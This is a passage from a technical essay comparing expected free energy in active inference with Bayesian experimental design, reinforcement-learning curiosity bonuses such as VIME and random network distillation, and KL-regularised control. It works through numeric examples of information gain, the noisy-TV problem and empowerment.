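Now give an active inference agent flat preferences, with C(o) = 1/K for each of K outcomes. Every outcome has the same penalty, ln K, so the expected cost is ln K whatever the agent does:

expected free energy = ln K − expected information gain

In the four-option example, K is 2 and ln K is 0.693. Expected free energy is 0.325 for TEST and 0.693 for the other three options, so TEST ranks first and the others tie, as they would under Lindley's measure. The tie includes SURE, which was the best option for an agent that preferred winning.

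Sajid and colleagues get the same result by setting the average log preference to zero. Strictly, this would require every outcome to have a preference probability of 1, which is impossible, but any constant gives the same ranking as long as it is the same for every option. If a modeller compares a two-way test with a four-way test and spreads preferences evenly over each test's own outcomes, the constants differ. This puts the four-way test at a disadvantage by adding ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.693 nats more to its expected free energy. Using one flat distribution over all the outcomes of all the options avoids this.

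The two rankings agree whenever the options have equal expected cost, even if preferences aren't flat. With the earlier preference of 0.75 for a win, TEST and COIN both have an expected cost of 0.837, so only information gain determines which has the lower expected free energy.

### Flat preferences over hidden states

Some versions of expected free energy attach the preferences to hidden states, and Sajid and colleagues give both versions. Flat preferences have different effects in the two. When the preferences are over states, the agent minimises D[p(s) ‖ C(s)] plus ambiguity. No option in the example changes the condition, so p(s) is always (0.5, 0.5). Flat preferences match this exactly, so the divergence is zero and the agent minimises only ambiguity.

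| Option | Expected information gain | Expected free energy, flat preferences over outcomes | Expected free energy, flat preferences over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| COIN | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| STEADY | 0 | 0.693 | 0.562 |
| SURE | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The agent now picks SURE, from which it learns nothing. Ambiguity is the entropy of the outcomes minus the information gain, so an option can have low ambiguity either because it is informative or because its outcome is predictable. For example, a broken thermometer that always reads 20°C has no ambiguity. Minimising ambiguity is a good substitute for maximising information only among options with equally unpredictable outcomes, such as TEST and COIN.

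If the agent's actions can change the state, flat preferences over states also reward it for making the state hard to predict, because the divergence between predicted and preferred states is then ln(number of states) − H(s). A modeller who wants optimal design should put the flat preferences on outcomes instead.

### Information about the wrong unknown

Even with flat preferences over outcomes, the agent may learn about something the experimenter doesn't care about. For this reason, MacKay's 1992 paper had separate criteria for gaining information about a model's parameters, gaining information about its predictions in a region of interest, and deciding between rival models. These criteria can lead to different choices of measurement. Rainforth and colleagues also allow the target to be almost anything, and they distinguish it from *nuisance parameters*, which are a necessary part of the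 model but which nobody wants to measure. They cite work suggesting that information gain about a model's parameters, a popular score in machine learning, is not the best choice when the aim is good predictions.

Expected free energy usually sums the information about all the agent's unknowns. The coin of unknown weighting from the previous section is as informative as TEST, but only about its own weighting, so with flat preferences the two tie at 0.325. An experimenter who wants to know the condition should still choose TEST.

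In general, for a nuisance parameter ψ:

gain about s and ψ together = gain about s + gain about ψ for someone who already knows s

The experimenter should leave the last part out of the score but keep it in the model. Rainforth and colleagues point out that in an adaptive experiment, the experimenter also has to keep updating beliefs about nuisance parameters, or they waste data that would improve later choices.

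### An approximate posterior

The definition of expected free energy contains the exact posterior, and *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) notes that the agent has to infer this posterior. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, say that it is standard in the field to use an approximation q(s|o) instead, and show that this gives only a bound unless inference is exact.

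The error can go in either direction. The overcautious agent from the previous section underestimates the information gain of TEST. An overconfident agent that moves to a probability of 0.99 after a result computes a gain of 0.637. The true gain is 0.368, and a result that settled the question completely would give 0.693. If the agent is overconfident about one instrument but not another, it may well choose the worse one. Keeping the inference error in the formula, as Millidge and colleagues do, helps only a little, because the overconfident agent's net figure is still 0.566.

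Researchers in experimental design make approximations too, but they can choose ones whose errors have a known direction. Rainforth and colleagues describe a method that keeps the log score and averages it over outcomes and states drawn from the model, not from the approximate posterior:

E[ln q(s|o) − ln p(s)] ≤ expected information gain

This gives 0.331 for the overcautious agent and 0.224 for the overconfident one. Both are too low, and neither can exceed 0.368. A program can therefore improve the approximation and the experiment together by increasing this number, without rewarding overconfidence.

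### Linear Gaussian models

In linear Gaussian models with additive control, the equation with flat preferences holds but gives every action the same value. A model is *linear Gaussian* if each state is a linear function of the previous one plus Gaussian noise, and each observation is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. Engineers use such models for tracking and for much of automatic control. Control is *additive* if an action only adds some amount to the state.

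Koudahl and colleagues show that the size of the push doesn't affect the expected information gain. A push moves the mean of the belief, which doesn't appear in the formula ½ ln(1 + v/r). They compared pushes of 1 and 10 in each of two dimensions and found identical gains. The precision of the push did affect the gain. Their settings imply a gain of 1.386 nats when the push has variance 1 and 1.792 nats when it has variance 3, which is higher only because a less precise push leaves more uncertainty to resolve.

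Koudahl and colleagues go too far when they also claim that an agent minimising the full expected free energy in these models has no drive to explore "under any circumstances", even if control is *multiplicative*, meaning that an action changes the factor that multiplies the state. Suppose the state has variance 1, both noises have variance 1, and the agent can multiply the state by 1 or by 2. The state's predicted variance is then 2 or 5, and the information gain is 0.549 or 0.896. The ambiguity is the same for both actions, so Koudahl and colleagues conclude that nothing remains to drive exploration. But the risk term contains minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and that entropy is higher by 0.347 for the second action, exactly the difference in information gain. Regrouping the terms has only moved the information gain into the risk term, so an agent with nearly flat preferences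 would multiply by 2.

Whether that is good experimental design depends on whether the goal is to gain the most information or to end with the least entropy. The agent gains more information about the new state but ends with a posterior variance of 0.833 instead of 0.667, because its action made the state more uncertain before the observation. Design theory normally rules this out by assuming, as Rainforth and colleagues do, that the prior doesn't depend on the experiment. Under that assumption the two goals are the same, but an agent whose actions change what it is trying to measure has to choose between them.

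Information matters again under additive control if the sensor's noise depends on the state, as it does for a camera that works badly in the dark. Corva (2026) gives an example in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, where the predicted variance is 2 and the noise variance is 1 + x², with x as the state. Staying at x = 0 gives an information gain of ½ ln 3 = 0.55 nats, while moving to x = 2 gives ½ ln(7/5) = 0.17 nats. Since the 1970s, control theorists have used the term *dual effect* for an action's influence on both the state and how well the controller will know it.

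Corva evaluates the noise at the most likely position, which exaggerates the difference between staying and moving. The agent is unsure where it is, and averaging the noise over its belief gives 3 for staying and 7 for moving, so the gains are 0.26 and 0.13. Staying is still better, but the margin is about a third of the original. Corva discusses this averaging and shows that his general result still holds.

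### When the model is wrong

Expected information gain is calculated using the model, so it can be misleading if the model is wrong. MacKay thought that the assumption of a correct model might prove the main weakness of all three of his criteria, and the four-option example shows how serious this weakness can be.

Suppose the agent believes that TEST is right 90% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time. The agent expects to gain 0.368 nats. After either result, it assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis the result favours, so its actual log score changes on average by 0.6 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.291 nats, which makes its forecasts worse than if it had not run the test. An agent that knew the true accuracy would gain 0.020 nats.

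Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an opponent who may replace the experimenter's model with any other within a fixed KL divergence of it. The experimenter picks the design whose worst case is best. The solution has a parameter α between 0 and 1, which expresses trust in the model, and it changes two things. Beliefs move less, because the experimenter raises the likelihood to the power α before applying Bayes' rule:

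robust posterior ∝ p(s) p(o|s)^α

The design's score also changes, to Sibson's mutual information, which equals the ordinary expected information gain when α is 1 and falls to zero as α does. For α near 1, it is roughly the ordinary expected gain minus a penalty for how much the gain varies between results.

With α = 0.5, the robust value of TEST is 0.223 instead of 0.368, and a result moves the belief to 0.75 instead of 0.9. If TEST is right only 60% of the time, the log score now falls by just 0.034. But if it is right 90% of the time, this caution reduces the improvement from 0.368 to 0.296.

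Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated experiments with deliberately wrong models. In a regression problem with more extreme measurements than the model allowed for, choosing a good design mattered far more than robustness. A good design cut the typical error from 0.682 to 0.257 with full trust in the model, and the lowest trust they tried reduced it only to 0.247. In an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two variants, robustness mattered more. The best ordinary design barely beat a random one (0.106 against 0.109), while α = 0.115 lowered the error to 0.071.

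In an A/B comparison with 100 participants, the ordinary criterion assigned 41 of them to the first variant, while the robust criterion assigned none for any α up to 0.147. That may reduce the average error of the two estimated rates, but most people run an A/B test to compare the variants, and here the estimate for the first variant would rest entirely on the prior. Making the criterion robust to a wrong model doesn't help if the experimenter has chosen the wrong quantity to estimate. There is also no formula for α, which Abdulsamad and colleagues describe as a subjective choice, like the prior.

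### Adaptive experiments

Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, used expected free energy to run a live quiz that measured the knowledge of 200 online participants, aiming to ask each person as few of 15 trivia questions as possible. The preferences were flat, so the program asked whichever question had the highest expected information gain, and it stopped when no question had an expected gain of at least 0.04 nats. By that rule, an agent in the four-option example would stop after two matching TEST results, because the expected gain from a third TEST would be only 0.021 nats.

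Participants answered 9.9 questions on average. To estimate how much information was lost by skipping the rest, Gautheron and colleagues reran the procedure on an older dataset in which everyone had answered all 15. It used 9.6 questions per person and kept 96% of the information, 0.76 nats out of 0.79. The same number of randomly chosen questions gave less information. This is good evidence for choosing questions by information gain, but not for active inference in particular, because with flat preferences the method is ordinary Bayesian design, as they acknowledge.

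The quiz is also a mild case of gathering information about the wrong unknown. Nobody had measured the difficulty of the questions beforehand, so the program had to learn that too, and the first participants answered nearly all 15 questions partly for the benefit of later participants. Gautheron and colleagues warn that this would be unfair in a test with consequences, because people who take it later get more accurate results.

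The second experiment was a search for the question that best separates people with and without a college education. The preferences were not flat this time, and the program favoured questions that already looked promising. In simulations on real answers, it found the best question up to three times as often as a fixed design that used every question equally. It was also competitive with Thompson sampling, a standard method for this kind of search, although its success depended on how heavily the preferences were weighted.

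Language models can choose questions in the same way. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had models play 20 Questions by listing candidate answers, proposing questions and estimating the information gain of each. One of their examples, in which the player is trying to identify a celebrity, closely resembles TEST and COIN. Asking whether the person is European has an outcome entropy of 0.97 bits and an ambiguity of 0.17, for a gain of 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 and an ambiguity of 0.88, for a gain of 0.01. This second question is like COIN because its answer is noisy and the player learns almost nothing from it.

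On average, the method won 37.4 percentage points more games than prompting the model to ask a good question. Choudhury and colleagues also tested a version that maximised outcome entropy and ignored ambiguity. It did worse in all 18 combinations of model and subject, by 13 points on average. This comparison isolates the ambiguity term unusually well, though the models date from 2024 and newer ones may benefit less from the method.

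Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, extend expected free energy to include information about the structure of the model, as well as its states and parameters. Their agent plays a game with three coloured balls and can see a ball's colour only by looking at that ball. Its model includes how the game works but not which rule makes a response correct, so it scores each action partly by how well the result should discriminate between candidate rules. To save computation, it fits one general model and uses it to calculate how well each restricted version would have explained the data, a method called *Bayesian model reduction*.

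Adding up several kinds of information, which looked like a fault earlier, can help here. Suppose COIN is equally likely to be a fair coin or a second bet on A that works just like TEST, and the experimenter wants to know which. Using COIN once reveals nothing about this, because it wins half the time either way while the condition is unknown. TEST alone reveals nothing about it either. But the two results together give 0.059 nats of information about COIN, because TEST provides evidence about the condition, which makes COIN's result informative. A *greedy* experimenter, who looks one step ahead and counts only information about COIN, has no reason to start. An agent that also values information about the condition takes TEST first and can then learn about COIN.

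Planning the whole sequence in advance also solves the problem, and it doesn't require valuing information that nobody wants. Rainforth and colleagues describe *deep adaptive design*, which trains a neural network before the experiment to choose each step from the record of all earlier ones, so as to maximise the total information gain. They report that it chooses better experiments than the greedy approach, and almost instantly. This seems to conflict with the claim by Friston and colleagues that "one cannot learn to be curious". They argue that the value of an observation changes as the agent learns, so there is no fixed rule to learn. That is true if the rule uses only the latest observation, but for a given model the full record determines what the agent believes, and a network can learn a fixed rule from that record to the next experiment.

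## How it compares with curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It tends to fail when rewards are rare, because an agent that starts out acting at random may never come across one. The usual remedy is a **curiosity bonus**, an extra reward that the agent generates for itself when it explores:

total reward = task reward + η × bonus

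The number η sets the weight of the bonus. Expected free energy with its sign reversed has the same form, since it is pragmatic value plus expected information gain. If the task reward is ln C(o), the bonus is information gain and η is 1, the average total reward for TEST is −0.837 + 0.368 = −0.469, which is exactly minus its expected free energy. For a single choice, the numbers are the same whether the information term is added to the reward or, as advocates of active inference stress, belongs to a single quantity. What the bonus rewards matters much more than this distinction.

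### What the bonuses pay for

The table gives six bonuses for a first try at TEST and at COIN.

| Bonus | Formula | TEST | COIN | Compared with expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | surprisal, or squared error | 0.693 | 0.693 | Equal on average if there is no noise |
| Learning progress | error of old model − error of new model | 0.511 | 0 | Close when updates are small |
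| Information gain | D[new belief ‖ old belief] | 0.368 | 0 | Equal on average |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of several models' predictions | 0.16 | 0 | Same ranking if noise is equal |
| Rarity | 1/√(number of visits) | 1 | 1 | No fixed relation |
| Empowerment | greatest mutual information of action and outcome | 0.223 | 0.223 | A different quantity |

Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes three curiosity rewards from his own work. His 1990 agents earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors, and his 1991 agents in proportion to the expected improvement in their predictions. A 1995 version used Bayesian surprise, the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. This is the curiosity reward closest to expected free energy, which was introduced about twenty years later.

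Prediction error stayed popular because it takes little compute. The expected surprisal of an outcome is its entropy, which equals information gain plus ambiguity, so prediction error is a good substitute for information gain when there is little noise or when every option is equally noisy, as in many video games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a half-broken wall is harder to predict than the full wall that comes back after a loss, so a curious agent tries to stay alive.

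Learning progress compares two models on the same data, one from before the latest observation and one from after it. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows that if a model is judged by how far it compresses the agent's history, and inference is exact, the improvement in compression is the prior-first form of Bayesian surprise, which is 0.511 for TEST. The two forms of Bayesian surprise nearly agree for small updates, and Houthooft and colleagues noticed no significant difference between them in experiments.

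Their own method, VIME, pays for information gain directly. The agent has a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state, and its reward is

r + η D[q(θ) after the step ‖ q(θ) before the step]

Here q is an approximation, because the exact posterior over a network's weights is impractical to compute. In simulated tasks where the only reward came at the end, such as getting a car out of a valley, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, while VIME did much better.

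Another way to approximate information gain is to train several models on the agent's experience and reward the agent when they disagree. Suppose half the models are sure of condition A and half are sure of B. MAX (Shyam and colleagues, 2019) takes the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. For TEST, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, exactly the information gain. Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020) uses the variance of the models' predictions, which is 0.16 for TEST if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) notes that such a variance approximates Bayesian surprise.

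The approximation leaves out measurement noise. With Gaussian noise, a measurement provides ½ ln(1 + v/r) nats of information, where v is the variance of the models' predictions and r is the variance of the noise. A measurement with v = 2 and r = 10 provides 0.091 nats, while one with v = 1 and r = 1 provides 0.347. An agent that considers only the models' variance would choose the first, even though it provides less information.

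### The noisy television

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for its own prediction error will be attracted to a television showing static or to a coin toss.

This happens quickly with TEST and COIN. Before the first choice, both have an expected surprisal of 0.693. After one TEST result, the expected surprisal of another TEST falls to 0.471, while COIN's remains at 0.693 throughout, so a prediction-error agent already prefers COIN. After a second matching result, TEST's expected surprisal is 0.346, and it approaches the ambiguity, 0.325, as the agent becomes sure of the condition. Over the same two results, the expected information gain from TEST falls from 0.368 to 0.146 to 0.021. COIN's is always zero, so an agent that follows information gain takes TEST a few times and then has little reason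 to choose either.

Information gain also behaves well when the agent has to learn that a coin is fair. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, give a formula for the value of one more observation when the agent has seen each of K outcomes n₁, …, n_K times, for n in total (the counts include a few imaginary ones that stand for its prior belief):

expected information gain = ln n − ψ(n + 1) − Σₖ (nₖ/n) [ln nₖ − ψ(nₖ + 1)]

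An agent that starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss considers every weighting of the coin equally likely. It expects to gain 0.193 nats of information about the weighting from its first toss. After 100 tosses, half of them wins, it expects to gain 0.005 nats from the next toss, although the surprisal of that toss is still 0.693 nats.

Schmidhuber illustrates the same point with coloured boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes contain white noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress only has to discover one policy, which is to open the next red box.

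If that solves the problem, it may seem odd that so many researchers went on using prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They changed what the agent has to predict instead. Their example of a trap is leaves moving in a breeze, which are impossible to predict pixel by pixel and make no difference to the agent. They train a network to work out which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. This network has a reason to encode whatever the agent's actions affect, and no reason to encode leaves. The bonus is the prediction error in its encoding φ:

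bonus = (η/2) ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

This deals with the leaves, but in our example it can fail in two opposite ways. If TEST and COIN are the only options, a win is equally likely under both, so the outcome doesn't help identify the action. The network can then ignore outcomes, including the TEST results that would reveal the condition. If SURE is also available, a loss proves that the agent did not choose SURE. Encoding outcomes then helps the network identify the action, but it also brings back COIN's noise. The large-scale study found the second failure in a 3D maze where the agent controlled a television. An agent that causes randomness can collect rewards from it without making progress.

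A more direct remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error, as in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). ("Aleatoric" uncertainty is the kind that more data would not remove.) If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected squared error is 0.25 for both TEST and COIN. For COIN, all of this is noise, so subtracting it leaves zero. For TEST, the noise within either condition is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so subtracting it leaves 0.16, the same as the ensemble's variance. Information gain is calculated by the same subtraction, with entropies in place of variances.

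The paper tested this in a grid world where one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced the number of states that a prediction-error agent visited, but barely affected the agent that estimated noise. Estimating noise works least well early in learning, when the agent can't easily tell noise from a pattern it has yet to discover. An agent that attributed all of TEST's variability to noise would see no reason to try it.

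### Paying for rarity

Random network distillation, the method in the paper by Burda and colleagues that describes the noisy-TV problem, avoids noise in another way. A network f with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to copy it:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The correct answer depends only on x, so randomness in what happens next cannot keep the error high. The error is high for observations unlike those the agent has already seen, so it can replace visit counts, which are useless when an agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice.

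Burda and colleagues also relate the error to the variance of an ensemble whose members are all trained to predict zero. On that reading, the error measures uncertainty about an arbitrary function, not about the environment. If TEST and COIN results are equally familiar, they earn equal bonuses, even if the agent could learn more from one than from the other.

The bonus was very effective in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and the method was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. When the task is finding rooms, what is rare is also useful, but that isn't true in general.

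Random network distillation is also partly vulnerable to the noisy television. The output of f is deterministic for any given frame of static, but each frame is new, so watching can still earn a bonus. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a 3D maze carries a television that it can watch at any time, and watching earned the highest bonuses under random network distillation. A modified version, which rewards the novelty of a surprise rather than its size, also favoured the television, though less strongly. It scored 0.9, while an agent with no curiosity reward scored 0.85 and no other curious agent scored higher than that.

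*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the target random, drawing it from a normal distribution for each state, which makes it possible to derive how the bonus should shrink. A predictor that averages n draws will typically miss the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as a count bonus. The analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, but a neural network tends to give similar states similar targets. Even if the assumption held, the bonus would be a more reliable measure of rarity but no closer to information gain.

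### When information gain brings the noise back

An agent can subtract only the noise that its model represents as noise. If it mistook COIN for a second test of the condition, it would compute an information gain of 0.368 for COIN.

Scaling the bonus can cause problems even if the model is right. Houthooft and colleagues divide each information gain by the typical size of recent ones to keep the bonus in a workable range. A gain of 0.005 from a nearly familiar coin then counts as much as a gain of 0.193 once did, provided the agent's other gains have shrunk too. They argue that the differences between gains vanish once the model has learned everything. But dividing by a shrinking number enlarges those differences again, so their argument holds only if the differences vanish faster than the gains themselves.

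An agent rewarded for exact information gain can also keep exploring indefinitely, always learning something true but possibly never doing anything else. Sun and colleagues imagine a row of slot machines in which machine n has n possible outcomes and the first pull yields roughly ln n nats of information. If larger and larger machines become available fast enough, the total information available is infinite even when the agent discounts future gains.

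A more serious difficulty arises only with information about hidden states, which can change at every step. VIME rewards information about parameters, which stay the same, so a model with a fixed number of them will eventually have little left to learn. If someone redrew the condition at random before each choice, TEST would be worth 0.368 every time, although each result would be out of date by the next choice. If the model's hidden state includes how the coin lands, COIN is worth 0.693 nats per toss. Expected free energy therefore has its own noisy-television problem whenever the model includes each frame of static in its hidden state.

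Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, tested a bonus for information about states. Their agent summarises each observation in an internal variable z, and the bonus is the KL divergence from its belief about z before the observation to its belief afterwards. In the first of two simulated mazes, one exit was close and gave a reward of 1, while the other was farther away, behind an obstacle, and gave either 0 or 10 with equal probability. In half of the runs, the walls near the worse exit changed colour at random on every step. They trained 360 agents of each of six types, with and without the flickering walls.

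Agents with a prediction-error bonus found the better exit significantly less often when the walls flickered, and some went round in circles looking at them. The flickering did not measurably harm agents with the information bonus. In both mazes, agents that combined curiosity with a reward for varied actions did best.

Tinker and colleagues explain that an agent can come to expect the noise, so that seeing it leaves its belief about z unchanged. This holds only if z leaves out the actual colours. If z recorded them, the agent would gain information at every step, because it could not have known the colours in advance. A penalty on the amount of detail in z presumably keeps them out, and the weight of that penalty is a setting. Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive brute-force search, and say that tuning the agent to ignore useless noise can be difficult. The experiment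 shows that information gain can resist noise in a learned model, but it may need tuning to do so.

They trace the distinction between the two kinds of information to simulations that Schwartenbeck and colleagues published in *eLife* in 2019. Exploration of hidden states favours options with unambiguous outcomes, like TEST. Exploration of parameters favours options whose probabilities are unknown, like a coin equally likely to be weighted to win 90% of the time or 10%. On a first try, that coin and TEST each have an information gain of 0.368, so only repeated choices can separate the drives. If the condition changes between trials, an agent exploring hidden states should keep taking TEST, while one exploring parameters should stop tossing the coin once it knows the weighting. Tinker and colleagues object that the simulated agents already knew the layout of their maze, which an agent in reinforcement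 learning normally has to discover.

### Rewards after the fact

A VIME agent gets its bonus after it has acted, seen the next state and updated its beliefs. It then has to learn which actions tend to lead to such bonuses. A planner that minimises expected free energy averages over possible outcomes before acting, so it can value TEST at 0.368 without having tried it. This is a difference in method rather than objective, since MAX and Plan2Explore, which both came out of reinforcement learning, also plan for information in advance.

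When an agent is rewarded for Bayesian surprise after each observation, its total reward can exceed the overall change in its belief. Suppose the agent takes TEST twice, and wins and then loses. Its two Bayesian surprises are 0.368 and 0.511, so it collects 0.879 nats of reward. But its belief is back at (0.5, 0.5), so the divergence between its first and last beliefs is zero. The two totals do agree in expectation before the first choice. The two TESTs have expected gains of 0.368 and 0.146 nats, which add up to the expected divergence between the first and last beliefs, 0.514 nats. Sun and colleagues conclude that information gain behaves like an additive reward only for an agent that is planning ahead.

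The bonus also shrinks as the agent learns. By the time a learning algorithm has established that TEST pays 0.368, it no longer does. A policy that sees only the latest observation cannot represent the rule "take TEST unless you have just taken it". The remedy is to let the policy depend on the agent's whole belief, and Sun and colleagues define a value of this kind:

value of an action = its expected information gain + average value of the best action afterwards

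Choosing the action with the highest value provably maximises the total expected information gain over a fixed number of steps. But the planner has to consider every sequence of actions and outcomes. With four possible actions and two outcomes for each, planning ten steps ahead means considering 8¹⁰ sequences, about a billion.

### Other motivations in the same loop

In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) concluded that active inference does not require expected free energy. They separated the theory into parts that its papers usually present together: how the agent infers, how it approximates that inference, how it scores plans and how it picks an action from the scores. Once the agent has predictions for each sequence of actions, it can score the sequences with any function that needs only those predictions. The paper gives several such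 functions.

One of these scores is the information gain of *knowledge-seeking agents*, which value only learning about their environment. It is identical to the novelty term in later versions of expected free energy. Another is *predictive information*, the mutual information between earlier and later observations. It is 0.222 nats for two TESTs, because the first result helps to predict the second. It is zero for two tosses of COIN, so it is not raised by noise either.

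They also tried to find or construct a model in which ordinary variational inference would produce the active inference of Friston's 2015 paper, but could not. In the published version, the prior over actions depends on the beliefs that the agent is still adjusting, so the quantity it minimises is not strictly a variational free energy. The epistemic priors of Nuijten and colleagues, eight years later, have the same dependence.

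**Empowerment** is the score furthest from information gain. It measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what it will observe:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(a; o)

The maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions. In the four-option example it is 0.223 nats, which the agent reaches by choosing SURE 60% of the time and TEST or COIN the rest of the time. Either works, since both win half the time.

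Empowerment ignores preferences. An agent that knows it is in condition A has an empowerment of 0.223. In B, where TEST almost always loses, its empowerment is 0.529, because it can win or lose nearly at will. An agent that maximized only empowerment would therefore prefer B.

An agent that maximizes empowerment values information only as a means of control. Biehl and colleagues score an action by the empowerment the agent will have afterwards, without letting the agent use the action's outcome. TEST and COIN then tie at 0.223. If the agent could use the outcome, its empowerment would be 0.446 after losing on TEST and 0.223 after winning, an average of 0.335, so TEST would beat COIN.

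Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that these motivations are variations on one theme, which is to keep entropy high subject to some constraint. This is a helpful way to line them up, because the constraint accounts for most of the differences:

- Expected information gain is the entropy of outcomes minus their entropy given the hidden state.
- Empowerment is the entropy of outcomes minus their entropy given the action, for the best mixture of actions.
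- *Maximum occupancy*, a more recent proposal by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, adds up the entropy of actions and of next states over time, and subtracts nothing.

An agent that counts the entropy of what happens next, with nothing subtracted, finds noise attractive in itself. It would value COIN at 0.693, as a prediction-error agent does. Kiefer points out that the main simulations of maximum occupancy gave this entropy a weight of zero by default and counted only the variety of actions. The agent in those simulations could also see the whole state, so they could not test how maximum occupancy compares with active inference when there is something hidden to find out.

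His other objection is that these agents avoid death only because the simulations model it as a state with no entropy. When a physical organism breaks down, entropy increases, so an agent that maximised entropy without a boundary between itself and its surroundings ought to favour death. He takes this to show that maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint that the agent must continue to exist as something that acts.

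Kiefer argues that minimising expected free energy makes an agent seek empowerment, in line with an earlier claim by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference when every plan has the same risk term. However, an agent can have empowerment even when it expects to gain no information. For example, an agent that perfectly understands a light switch has an empowerment of 0.693 because it can choose between light and dark, but the expected information gain from either action is zero.

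Kiefer's derivation also starts from the entropy of plans, but mutual information requires the entropy of outcomes. These differ whenever several plans can lead to the same outcome. If the agent picks each of the four options with equal probability, the mutual information between option and outcome is 0.134 nats. Kiefer's expression gives 0.899 nats, which is above the maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) for an outcome that is either a win or a loss.

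### Which signal people follow

*The curse of optimism*, a 2022 study by Modirshanechi and colleagues, tested people in a situation similar to the noisy television. Participants searched for rewards in an environment where one region was highly random and contained no reward. They kept going back to that region, and more often when they were optimistic about finding other rewards. Algorithms that seek novelty, meaning rarely visited states, reproduced this pattern, while those that seek surprise or information gain did not.

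In that task, people explored more like an agent with a count bonus than like one that minimises expected free energy. The researchers suggest that people rely on novelty because it takes little computation, even though it is not the best guide. Participants may instead have been seeking information gain, because they suspected that the random region had a pattern they had not found yet. Returning there would then be sensible, though based on a mistaken model. This explanation is hard to rule out from choices alone, because almost any visit is informative under some belief. A fair test would also have to measure what the participants believed about the region.

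## How it compares with KL-regularised control

Engineers were using a KL divergence as a controller's objective well before active inference existed. Kárný (1996), in *Towards Fully Probabilistic Control Design*, described a system's actual and desired behaviour as probability distributions and had the controller minimise the divergence between them. He did this because minimising an average loss in the traditional way took too much computing for most applications. About a decade later, Kappen and Todorov arrived at a closely related problem, now called KL control. With the right choice of costs, its objective is the risk term of expected free energy plus a constant.

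### The controller's problem

The *passive dynamics* p(x'|x) are the probabilities of the next state x' when nobody controls the system. In Todorov's 2006 paper, a controller may replace them with any distribution q over next states, as long as q gives no probability to states that could never follow by chance. The controller pays the expected cost of the next state plus the KL divergence of q from the passive dynamics:

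objective = E[cost(x')] + D[q ‖ p]

Todorov interprets the divergence as a payment. Before each transition, the controller agrees to pay ln(q/p) for whichever state comes next. It pays if it has made that state more probable and gets a refund if it has made it less probable. Suppose a win and a loss are equally probable without control. A controller that raises the chance of a win to 0.75 pays 0.405 nats after a win and gets back 0.693 after a loss, so it pays 0.131 on average, compared with 0.693 to guarantee a win.

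To solve the problem, multiply the passive dynamics by exp(−cost) and normalise:

q*(x') = p(x'|x) exp(−cost(x')) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x'|x) exp(−cost(x')) over all next states. Taking logs gives cost = ln p − ln q* − ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

objective = D[q ‖ q*] − ln Z

Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero when q equals q*. So q* minimises the total, which is then −ln Z.

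*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin that the controller can bias, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The total cost is lowest, at 0.380, when the probability of heads is 0.27. Forcing the coin to land tails has a total cost of 0.693, which is higher than the 0.5 for leaving the coin alone.

### Why the Bellman equation becomes linear

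In a longer problem, the controller also has to consider where the next state leads. Let c(x) be the cost of being in state x, and v(x) the expected total cost from x onwards under the best control. The Bellman equation, the standard recursion for such problems, is then

v(x) = c(x) + min { D[q ‖ p] + E[v(x')] }

where the minimum is over q. Normally this minimum makes the equation hard to solve. Here it is the one-step problem again, with v(x') as the cost, so its value is already known:

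v(x) = c(x) − ln Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x'))

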